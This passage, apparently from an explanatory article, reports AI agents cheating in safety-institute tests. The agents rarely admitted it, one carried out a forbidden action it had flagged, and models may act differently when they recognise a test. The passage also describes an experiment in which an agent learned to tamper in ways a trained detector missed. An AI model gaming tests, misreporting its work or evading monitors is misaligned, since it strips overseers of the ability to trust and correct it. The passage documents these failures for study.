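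Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in other cases GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out. A model that recognises tests may also behave differently during them, as Volkswagen's software did. OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

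Uesato and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can learn from a detector. They trained a network to recognise tampering with the blocks, using examples from agents that gained nothing by avoiding detection. It detected all the tampering by a standard agent held back for the test. They then used the detector while training a new agent, subtracting a penalty from the reward when it indicated possible tampering and ending the episode when it put the probability above 50 per cent. The new agent eventually found a way of tampering that the detector did not recognise. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of all episodes it did so without being stopped.
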